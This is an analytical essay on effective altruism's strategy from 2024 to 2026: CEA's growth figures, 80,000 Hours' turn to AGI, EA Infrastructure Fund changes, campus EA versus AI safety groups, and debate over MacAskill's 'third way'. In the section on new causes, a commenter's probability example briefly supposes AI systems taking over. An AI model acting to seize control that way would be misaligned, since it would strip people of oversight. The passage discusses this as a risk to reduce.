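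In 2024 CEA deliberately put growth aside. It cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24%, mostly by running cheaper events, and hired more than 20 people. In March 2025 it made growth the centre of its strategy, calling this the first concerted effort to expand EA since FTX collapsed. CEA reasoned that more people using EA's principles would do more good, and that a growing movement would show funders and members that EA had recovered. It also planned to improve EA's reputation and separate legally from Effective Ventures.

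CEA sorted the people who used its programmes into tiers, from those who had just begun exploring EA to those already in jobs it considered high-impact. It aimed to increase each tier by 7.5–10% in 2025. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, reported growth of 20–25%. The percentages below come from the published counts, some of which are rounded:

| Whom CEA counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
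|---|---|---|---|
| People exploring EA | 47,000 | 58,000 | 23% |
| People actively involved | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| People committing to substantial action | 3,900 | 4,900 | 26% |
| People in high-impact jobs who had recently used CEA's programmes | 2,250 | 2,700 | 20% |
| EA Global attendees | 2,294 | 2,943 | 28% |
| EA Forum users who logged in | 11,318 | 11,419 | 1% |

CEA achieved this with almost no increase in spending, excluding the cost of projects it had newly absorbed. This was a real recovery in the use of its programmes after two years of decline, but it is weaker evidence that the movement grew. For example, CEA reached more people through EA Summits by holding nine instead of three. Total attendance rose from 409 to 1,095, while average attendance fell from about 136 people per summit to 122.

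The jobs figure needs the most care. CEA searched LinkedIn for people who had used its programmes in the previous three years and now held a high-impact job. It does not claim to have caused their career changes. Around 30% of the increase came from people who already had such jobs and had only just encountered CEA. The total does not specify how many of the jobs were in AI safety, so it cannot show whether a principles-first organisation sends people into a wider range of careers than an AI-focused one.

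Other parts of the strategy went less well. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports that the communications team began 2025 with one full-time member, aimed for seven and ended the year with three. Some candidates were nervous about applying because of real or perceived damage to EA's reputation. Public opinion of EA seemed to have stabilised, but CEA did not claim credit for this. CEA was also still part of Effective Ventures. It set a growth target of 10–15% for 2026, lower than the growth it had just achieved, so that staff could prepare for much faster growth from 2027.

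### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

In March 2025, the same month CEA published its growth strategy, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had kept covering others. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains that staff now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have guessed five years earlier. They believed they had limited time to influence it before governments and companies settled on laws and norms. They also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well while still covering everything else.

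80,000 Hours said its website would keep its old articles on other causes, and its job board would still list some jobs outside AI, though fewer. Almost all new articles would have to be relevant to AGI. They could still cover pandemics and nuclear weapons where AI makes them more dangerous, because staff would judge work by how much it helped AI go better rather than by how closely it was related to AI. 80,000 Hours also said it would do less to build the EA community and would barely investigate careers in other fields. It referred readers who wanted those things to CEA, Animal Advocacy Careers and a careers organisation called Probably Good.

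80,000 Hours described its shift to AI as an application of EA's principles, because it still aimed to do the most good and had concluded that it could do so by focusing on AI. It called the shift a bet and planned to work out what evidence would show that it was mistaken. It did not think that everyone should work on AI.

The most detailed objection under the 80,000 Hours announcement came from a commenter who liked the new plan but wanted it to have a separate name. The commenter argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building an audience that trusted it to compare causes, and that smaller projects could not quickly replace it. The commenter added that if AGI was five years away, the world also needed people to reduce nuclear risks in the meantime, including people who did not believe in short timelines. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website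 and might still create one, but that this would not settle what to do with its existing staff or its existing site, which did not convey how urgent the staff thought AI had become.

Another critic said that 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring the comparison of causes finished. Koehler answered that people and organisations have always needed some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. Malaria charities have one too, and nobody accuses them of abandoning EA. But students went to 80,000 Hours to find out which problem to work on, and few people go to a malaria charity for that. The old 80,000 Hours articles will become less useful for choosing a problem as they age.

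Robinson's chief of staff wrote the public reply for CEA. He said CEA's approach "remains the same today" and that it was as committed as ever to increasing the number of people who act on EA's principles. He thought 80,000 Hours was applying those principles too, even if CEA might disagree with some particulars. He was sad that such a strong team would no longer serve EA as directly, and he expected CEA to fill some of the gaps.

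CEA has filled part of the gap with two projects, though neither replaces years of research into careers outside AI. In 2025 it launched a four-day online course for people who want to change careers. It had also taken over the EA Opportunities Board, a listing its previous operator was about to drop, though that was in January, before the 80,000 Hours announcement.

### EAIF's unfinished question

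In December 2023, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) narrowed its scope to principles-first projects and promised to define its vision more clearly. In a 2024 update, Harri Besceli, a manager at the fund, said that defining the vision was no longer a priority. He admitted that knowing what to fund was one of EAIF's main challenges, but he thought the 2023 post described its focus well enough. He preferred to find out what the community needed and to answer applicants on time, which the fund had often failed to do. Several of his colleagues worked on EAIF for only about five hours a week. He expected EAIF's focus to overlap with CEA's new account of "principles-first", but the fund had not committed to that account.

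Around the end of that year, the EA Infrastructure Fund reported that it had enough money and wanted more good applications. It was interested in projects to improve EA's reputation, find new donors and help members reason better, and in work Good Ventures had stopped supporting, such as outreach to people under 18. One grant paid for rationality workshops for 100 to 240 members in the Netherlands. The fund had supported very little work on reputation because hardly anyone had applied. A clear rule about what counts as principles-first cannot help much if few people propose the projects a fund wants.

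EAIF joined CEA in July 2025, when CEA merged with EA Funds. In spring 2026, EA Funds began looking for a full-time head of EAIF. Loic Watine, the new director of EA Funds, called EAIF's future focus "an open question" and wanted the new head to decide which grants to prioritise and how EAIF should differ from other funders. His model was the Animal Welfare Fund, whose annual fundraising had grown from about $3 million to $10 million after it hired a full-time leader.

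This did not reopen the whole argument of 2023, because EAIF would still support the movement generally, through work such as comparing causes and building communities, and Watine asked for a head committed to EA's principles. EAIF's relationship with CEA was still unsettled. Watine thought EAIF was valuable partly because it could fund things CEA would not choose to do, yet its new head would also oversee CEA's grants to professional city and national groups, which have their own sources of money.

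### What happened on campuses?

Little data is available on how far AI safety groups have displaced EA groups since *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* appeared in 2023. After seeing much discussion of a decline, Leong (2024) asked organisers for their impressions in *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* *AI safety university organizing*, which collects opinions from organisers of 13 groups, says that AI safety groups have "grown rapidly" worldwide.

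The best count of AI safety groups comes from Kairos, a nonprofit that supports them. In autumn 2025 its Pathfinder programme had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, and Kairos had helped start more than 40 groups. The total number of AI safety groups must be higher, since some have no Pathfinder fellow.

About 700 students finished introductory courses at groups in CEA's general support programme in 2025, up from about 650. At the "pilot universities", where CEA gives groups more intensive help, the number rose from 113 to 235. This is an increase of 108%, although Li and colleagues list it as growth of 209%; 235 is about 208% of 113. CEA also added groups to both programmes, so the typical group may have grown less than the totals did.

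One of the groups CEA revived was at Stanford, where an organiser had planned a separate AI alignment group in 2022, though the AI group may not have caused the EA group's decline. By autumn 2024, every EA group at a pilot university was receiving more applications for its introductory course than a year earlier. Any students these groups were still losing to AI safety groups were too few to stop them from growing.

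That does not rule out displacement in 2023, or at universities where CEA gives less help. Measuring it would require listing the active EA and AI safety groups at the same universities each year, and recording where organisers went when an EA group closed. Participant numbers alone are not enough to tell whether students at a university lost interest in EA or the only good organiser left to run an AI safety group.

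Funding for these groups changed more clearly. Open Philanthropy had passed its funding for EA student groups to CEA, and in July 2025 it handed most of its funding for AI safety student groups to Kairos. Open Philanthropy said that it preferred to move small grant programmes to other organisations when possible, and that nobody had been ready to take this one before. It still considered student groups extremely valuable. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, said that Kairos would combine the money with mentoring in a single programme. CEA had once supported AI safety organisers because no established organisation was doing so.

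Kairos has grown quickly since. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* records a grant of $886,285 from Open Philanthropy in October 2024. Kairos (2026) announced that it had raised $50 million, more than twice what CEA spent on its operations in 2025. Not all of this will go to student groups, because Kairos also runs a large research programme, and it may spread the money over several years. It had only three staff in January 2026, which suggests that much of its expansion is still to come.

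### Did anyone plan the division of labour?

By late 2026 the organisations had settled into different roles. CEA taught general principles, while 80,000 Hours had made AI its default direction and required a strong case for changing it. EAIF supported the movement as a whole, but its exact purpose was undecided when it began searching for a new head that spring. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for both kinds of work, and in June the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026) still listed support for group organisers among its funding opportunities.

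The organisations made these decisions mostly for separate reasons. Open Philanthropy's 2023 shift was under way before leaders discussed it together, and CEA's board was willing to consider other directions. EAIF adopted its principles-first scope before Robinson became CEA's chief executive, and 80,000 Hours changed because its staff came to expect AGI sooner. The decisions can still look like a plan, because Robinson had called for a mix of approaches in 2024, 80,000 Hours sent people to CEA for EA community building, and each kind of student group ended up with its own specialist supporter.

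Other organisations were moving towards AI at the same time. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024) summarised more than 25 conversations held around the Bay Area conference, mostly with senior people in the field. Participants described a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety, partly because existing organisations had shifted their effort towards it. Rethink Priorities, for example, had started an AI policy think tank.

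The student groups come closest to a deliberate division, because one funder, Open Philanthropy, chose who would support each kind of group. But its stated aim was to hand off small grants, and it had to wait until Kairos was ready. Elsewhere the organisations made their own choices and then adjusted to one another's. When 80,000 Hours gave up research into careers outside AI, it announced that the work would be more neglected and invited others to start new projects. If the organisations had planned the division together, they would probably have found someone to take over that research first.

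## Do newer proposals resolve the choice?

In October 2025, MacAskill described two attitudes to EA that he kept encountering. Some people, often those working on AI safety, thought the movement had done its job and could fade away. Others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which began as a memo for that year's Meta Coordination Forum, argues for a "third way", in which EA would help the transition to human-level AI go well while keeping its existing causes.

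Much of that work lies outside what people usually call AI safety. Even if an AI system does exactly what its owners want, the owners might use it to seize power. Nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer, or when they should refuse an instruction. MacAskill's list also includes AI-driven persuasion, the preservation of democracy and the governance of space. He thinks these problems together matter at least as much as technical alignment and pandemics, and that hardly anyone is training to work on them. He suggested rough shares:

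| Part of EA | Suggested share |
|---|---|
| Course material | 30% or more on causes other than AI safety, pandemics, animal welfare and global health |
| Online debate | About 50% on the transition to a world with AGI |
| Current work | About 15% of people mainly working outside the established causes, rising to 30% or more |
| Career plans | 50% or more of people considering such a move within a few years |

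In an eight-week course, 30% is between two and three weeks. MacAskill proposes a larger share for online debate because he thinks the ideas are fresher and AI attracts more interest. One commenter, who agreed with much of the post, would worry if AI took up more than 50–60% of EA's discussion. The commenter thinks a range of causes shows that people can accept the same principles and still disagree.

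MacAskill's suspicion that "principles-first" can become cover for the usual causes reflects how he thinks about AI. He sees it more as a set of predictions that affect most causes than as a single cause. For instance, someone working on global poverty might ask how poor countries could share in the wealth that AI creates. On this view, a course that never changes its list of causes isn't neutral. A fixed 30% could become outdated in the same way, but MacAskill offered his figures as a starting point and treats his own focus as a plan for the next five years.

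Zabel's 2022 memo had urged recruiters to talk less about EA and more about existential risk. MacAskill wrote that this might have been good advice then but that the pendulum had since swung too far. In reply, Zabel, speaking only for herself, agreed. She added that most of EA's early thinkers still held its values and had only concluded that acting on them didn't require much focus on EA itself. She didn't say how much the emphasis should shift back toward EA.

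### Can students be ready in time?

MacAskill guessed that the shift from EA groups to AI safety groups on campuses was probably a mistake, or at least went too far, though he admitted not knowing the details. His main argument was about timing: a typical EA group member might be 20 in 2025 and need three years before contributing much to AI safety, which would be in 2028. This fits his 2023 estimate that most 18-year-olds would need at least five years, since both imply that people start contributing at about 23.

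A 20-year-old who joined a group in 2026 would start work in 2029. If the critical period for technical safety work ended in 2027, this student would miss it. If it ended in 2030, the student would have two years to help, and if it ended in 2035, seven. Extra researchers would be most valuable if time were short, but then students would arrive too late. Questions about AI rights or the concentration of power, however, would remain even after people had solved alignment. MacAskill did not think the argument was conclusive yet, but expected it to get stronger.

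Bergal has seen students do useful work within a year, which also casts doubt on the three-year delay. With a one-year delay, MacAskill's student would start in 2026 and have four years before 2030 instead of two.

Some of the newer questions also have deadlines. Safeguards against using AI to seize power are useful only if they exist before someone tries, and AI companies are already deciding how their systems should behave. The timing argument is therefore stronger for governing space than for preventing an AI-assisted coup. MacAskill accepts that work on his new causes would achieve less if powerful AI arrived within about three years, but thinks it would still achieve something.

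Another reason he gave for raising these subjects at university was that students have time to explore strange ideas in depth. The best counterargument he had heard was that interest in AI safety is booming, and a university without an AI safety group will miss the chance to build on it. He found this strong enough to make his answer depend on the university. His best guess was that universities should have both kinds of group where possible, with shared events on the wider questions, and that AI safety groups should cover more of those questions themselves.

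That last suggestion weakens his case for EA groups, just as the option of adding ethics to AI safety courses weakened Koehler's. One commenter had found the AI safety group at university much more serious and intellectually alive than the EA group. The commenter said, with some exaggeration, that the EA group attracted people who preferred talking about ideas to acting on them, and feared that MacAskill's topics could make this worse.

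### Are the new causes ready for recruits?

In a comment on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, Toby Ord showed why expecting AI to take over doesn't make the wider questions a distraction. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 90% chance that people waste most of the future's potential value. The chance of a very good future is then 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Eliminating either risk would raise it to 10%, but halving both would raise it to about 30% (0.55 × 0.55).

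MacAskill replied with a case less favourable to his own proposal. If people would lose only half of the future's value after avoiding a takeover, the expected value starts at 5% of the best possible future. Eliminating the risk of takeover raises this to 50%, while halving both that risk and the loss raises it to only 41%. He still favoured working on both, because halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one.

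But the new causes have few organisations or fellowships that recruits could join. MacAskill compares them to AI safety and pandemic prevention in about 2014. He expects that, for a while, many people will discuss these causes, a few will build the field, and most will follow other careers while looking for a chance to switch. Funding may be less scarce than projects to fund. A member of an Open Philanthropy team that funds field building wrote that the team was open to funding more of these areas than it received applications for.

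The commenter who had preferred the AI safety group would not want typical recruits to work on these questions yet, because mentors are scarce and progress is hard to judge, so newcomers could easily push a young field in a bad direction. The few people unusually suited to such work could also do a lot of good in AI safety.

Someone already working on some of these topics worried instead that the many consequentialists EA attracts, who judge actions by their results, tend to analyse problems in terms of individuals and so could overlook how AI changes cultures and institutions. This researcher probably wouldn't press a button that doubled the number of people in these fields if all the newcomers leaned consequentialist. MacAskill answered that EA need not be the centre of this work, but that almost nobody else was doing it. He pointed out that early alignment research also came almost entirely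 from EA and the rationalist community. Other commenters thought he had overstated the neglect in some areas, especially democracy, where AI ethicists and other organisations were already active.

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, thought that some of the problems might take decades to solve, so humanity would need a long pause in AI development. People whose careers depended on having promising solutions might then resist the pause. MacAskill, who also favours slowing down, replied that short delays are especially valuable, and that going from six months to a year helps at least as much as going from ten years to twenty. Dai answered that this may be wrong if several problems all have to be solved. With four independent problems, for example, a 50% chance of solving each gives a 6% chance of solving them all, while a 90% chance gives 66%.

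### Does EA need new ideas?

MacAskill also hoped that these questions would revive a movement he found "intellectually adrift". He thought the EA Forum had become dull and that many early members had stopped taking part in public debate. Nick Laing, a commenter, objected that new ideas are a poor measure of a movement's success. He listed achievements such as progress against factory farming and the $310 million that GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. He also warned against moving people to a new cause just as their experience in the old one begins to produce results.

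MacAskill replied that he doesn't value new ideas for their own sake. If AI is about to change the world very quickly, it would be surprising if the priorities people chose beforehand were still the right ones. Laing's examples show that EA does a lot of good, but they can't show whether the same people would do more good elsewhere.

The state of the Forum is also weak evidence about how much thinking goes on. An academic commented that people who once wrote for the Forum now often publish in magazines and journals, which give EA ideas more scrutiny and a wider audience. Another reader suspected that concern for EA's survival was shaping the argument, since someone who only wanted to do good would have no reason to start by asking how to revive a particular movement.

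### Growth or culture?

MacAskill distinguishes between increasing EA's inputs, mainly money and people, and improving what the movement does with them. He thinks the second has become more valuable than further growth. A simplified version of his model is:

value = A × (inputs)^0.7

A stands for EA's culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent is below 1 because each additional person or dollar achieves less than the one before. MacAskill gives no number, so the 0.7 is invented. Doubling the inputs would multiply value by 2^0.7, or about 1.62, the same effect as increasing A by about 62%.

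The model also shows why culture matters more as a movement grows. Suppose that 100 people produce 100 units of value:

| Size of movement | Value added by ten more people | Value added by a 10% rise in A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 6.9 | 10 |
| 200 people | 5.6 | 16.2 |

MacAskill expected EA's inputs to grow anyway, as staff at AI companies gave away money and more people took an interest in AI. He also thought that culture could improve faster than recruitment produces results, though he still wanted some organisations to concentrate on growth. His model leaves out what it would take to raise A by 10%, and nobody can count A the way CEA counts conference attendees. He thought people should look for particular problems in the culture and fix them rather than rely on metrics.

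The formula also treats culture and growth as independent, which Besceli (2026) disputes in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*. Besceli, who worked on CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021 and managed grants at EAIF until March 2026, supports the principles-first approach. But he argued in May that CEA's pursuit of growth was making EA more ideological and less truth-seeking. In the invented model, the 25% growth that CEA reported for some of its tiers in 2025 would raise value by about 17%, and a fall of about 15% in A would cancel that gain.

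Besceli's best evidence comes from running a CEA programme that funded local groups between 2018 and 2021. He decided whether to renew grants largely by looking at members who had found potentially impactful jobs. He now thinks this was a mistake, because it gave organisers a reason to push people towards careers that CEA would recognise. Students seeking advice might not know that the organiser's funding depended on which jobs they took. Besceli couldn't say how much this had changed the advice organisers gave. He suspected that funders still judge groups this way but didn't know.

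Like Robinson, Besceli worried about an echo chamber, in which people who doubt EA's usual conclusions gradually leave. He credited CEA with measures against this, including a contest for criticism of EA, but thought they did not fix the underlying problem. He thought it would be more honest to recruit for AI safety directly if the real aim is to move people into it.

The rest of his evidence is weaker. He cited a Twitter poll in which 70% of respondents called EA an ideology, but it was taken in 2022, years before CEA's growth strategy. He also observed that none of the long-standing members he knew belonged to a local group and few were active on the Forum. Koehler replied that these members still donate, work on important problems and discuss how to do good, but elsewhere. Another commenter suggested that many of them work in EA jobs and don't want more events after work.

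Tristan Katz, who knows the Swiss groups, thought Besceli gave very little evidence. Katz said that organisers there still ask newcomers to compare causes for themselves, and he saw nothing wrong with also explaining EA's usual answers, as a science teacher explains how a cell works. When another commenter asked whether EA could be that confident in its answers, Katz suggested economics or conservation biology as a better comparison. James Herbert cited 2024 survey data showing stable satisfaction overall, though older members were less satisfied. Another reader noted that the data are too early to show the effects of the growth strategy.

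McCurdy, who leads CEA's work on growth, replied on 8 June. She said that both growing and holding back have downsides, and that questions don't help anyone unless someone acts on them, so CEA needs some measure of whether people take useful action, even though every measure has drawbacks. She asked for evidence of where CEA's work was harming the community. She also pointed to CEA's safeguards, which Li and colleagues describe. CEA says that it does not lower important standards to meet targets, and it tracks what attendees do after events as well as how many attend.

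These safeguards protect quality, but they don't fully answer Besceli's objection. CEA's planned main growth goal from 2027 is to increase the number of people who make significant contributions, such as changing careers. That is close to the measure Besceli regrets using. The goal need not favour AI if CEA counts a wide range of jobs, but organisers would still have a reason to prefer members who move into jobs that CEA counts. Richard Ngo, commenting on Besceli's post, also objected to judging student groups by job placements, because he feared that the rest of EA might become mainly a source of recruits for Anthropic.

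### Teaching without steering

Matt Reardon's *Effective altruism will be great again* (2026) proposes a more thorough break with such measures. Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, was starting a project to revive in-person EA communities. He accepts that a professional AI safety field, open to people with no interest in EA, was a worthwhile experiment. But he argues that so many people left EA for that field after FTX collapsed that too few remained to teach EA's ideas. He wants newcomers to start with how to do good, form their own view of the world and tell experienced members where they are wrong.

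In the discussion that followed, Reardon decided not to judge how well people use EA's tools by the conclusions they reach. Counting how many participants join particular organisations seemed too prescriptive to him. He would instead ask whether members raise good objections or teach him something important about big problems. He would still consider the project a failure if very few of them went on to do ambitious, useful work, but he would take a broad view of what counts as such work.

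This gives members more freedom than a list of approved jobs, but it depends heavily on one organiser's judgement, and that organiser may be more impressed by objections that resemble their own doubts. Reardon's main evidence is that the most impressive people he asks usually came to their work through EA's abstract questions. Like Parikh's list of leading AI safety researchers, this evidence doesn't show how many people came the same way and achieved little.

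Readers of Reardon's essay also questioned whether such a community could hold together. One said that about half of the potential audience thinks AI is clearly the biggest issue and the other half thinks it is overhyped, making it hard to design a course for both. Reardon replied that EA should be where people form their views in the first place. A commenter on MacAskill's post had suggested two introductory courses, one with much more AI, with each including some material from the other. That would suit people who arrive with strong opinions, but they would spend less time with those who disagree.

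A researcher outside AI safety doubted that EA could value its tools more than its conclusions while treating AI as the settled answer. The researcher's goals hadn't changed, but conferences had become less useful as more conversations turned to AI. If people like this leave, the movement loses many of those best placed to notice its mistakes.

Some readers of Besceli's post wanted to change who pays organisers. One suggested that local groups charge membership fees and, like the Quakers, have paid administrators handle the logistics while volunteers lead. An organiser's salary would no longer depend on what members believe or which jobs they take. Another reader had proposed member funding in London but could not persuade the organisers, who already had secure salaries from foundations. Student groups would find member funding even harder, since most students have little money.

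The range of student groups is also widening. In *Launch a biosecurity group on your campus*, sharmaayushmaan (2026) offers to mentor students who want to start groups devoted to preventing dangerous pandemics. The writer works on CEA's Groups team but made the offer in a personal capacity. A large university might be able to support EA, AI safety and biosecurity groups and hold the shared events that MacAskill wants, but a university with one good organiser would still have to choose among the three.
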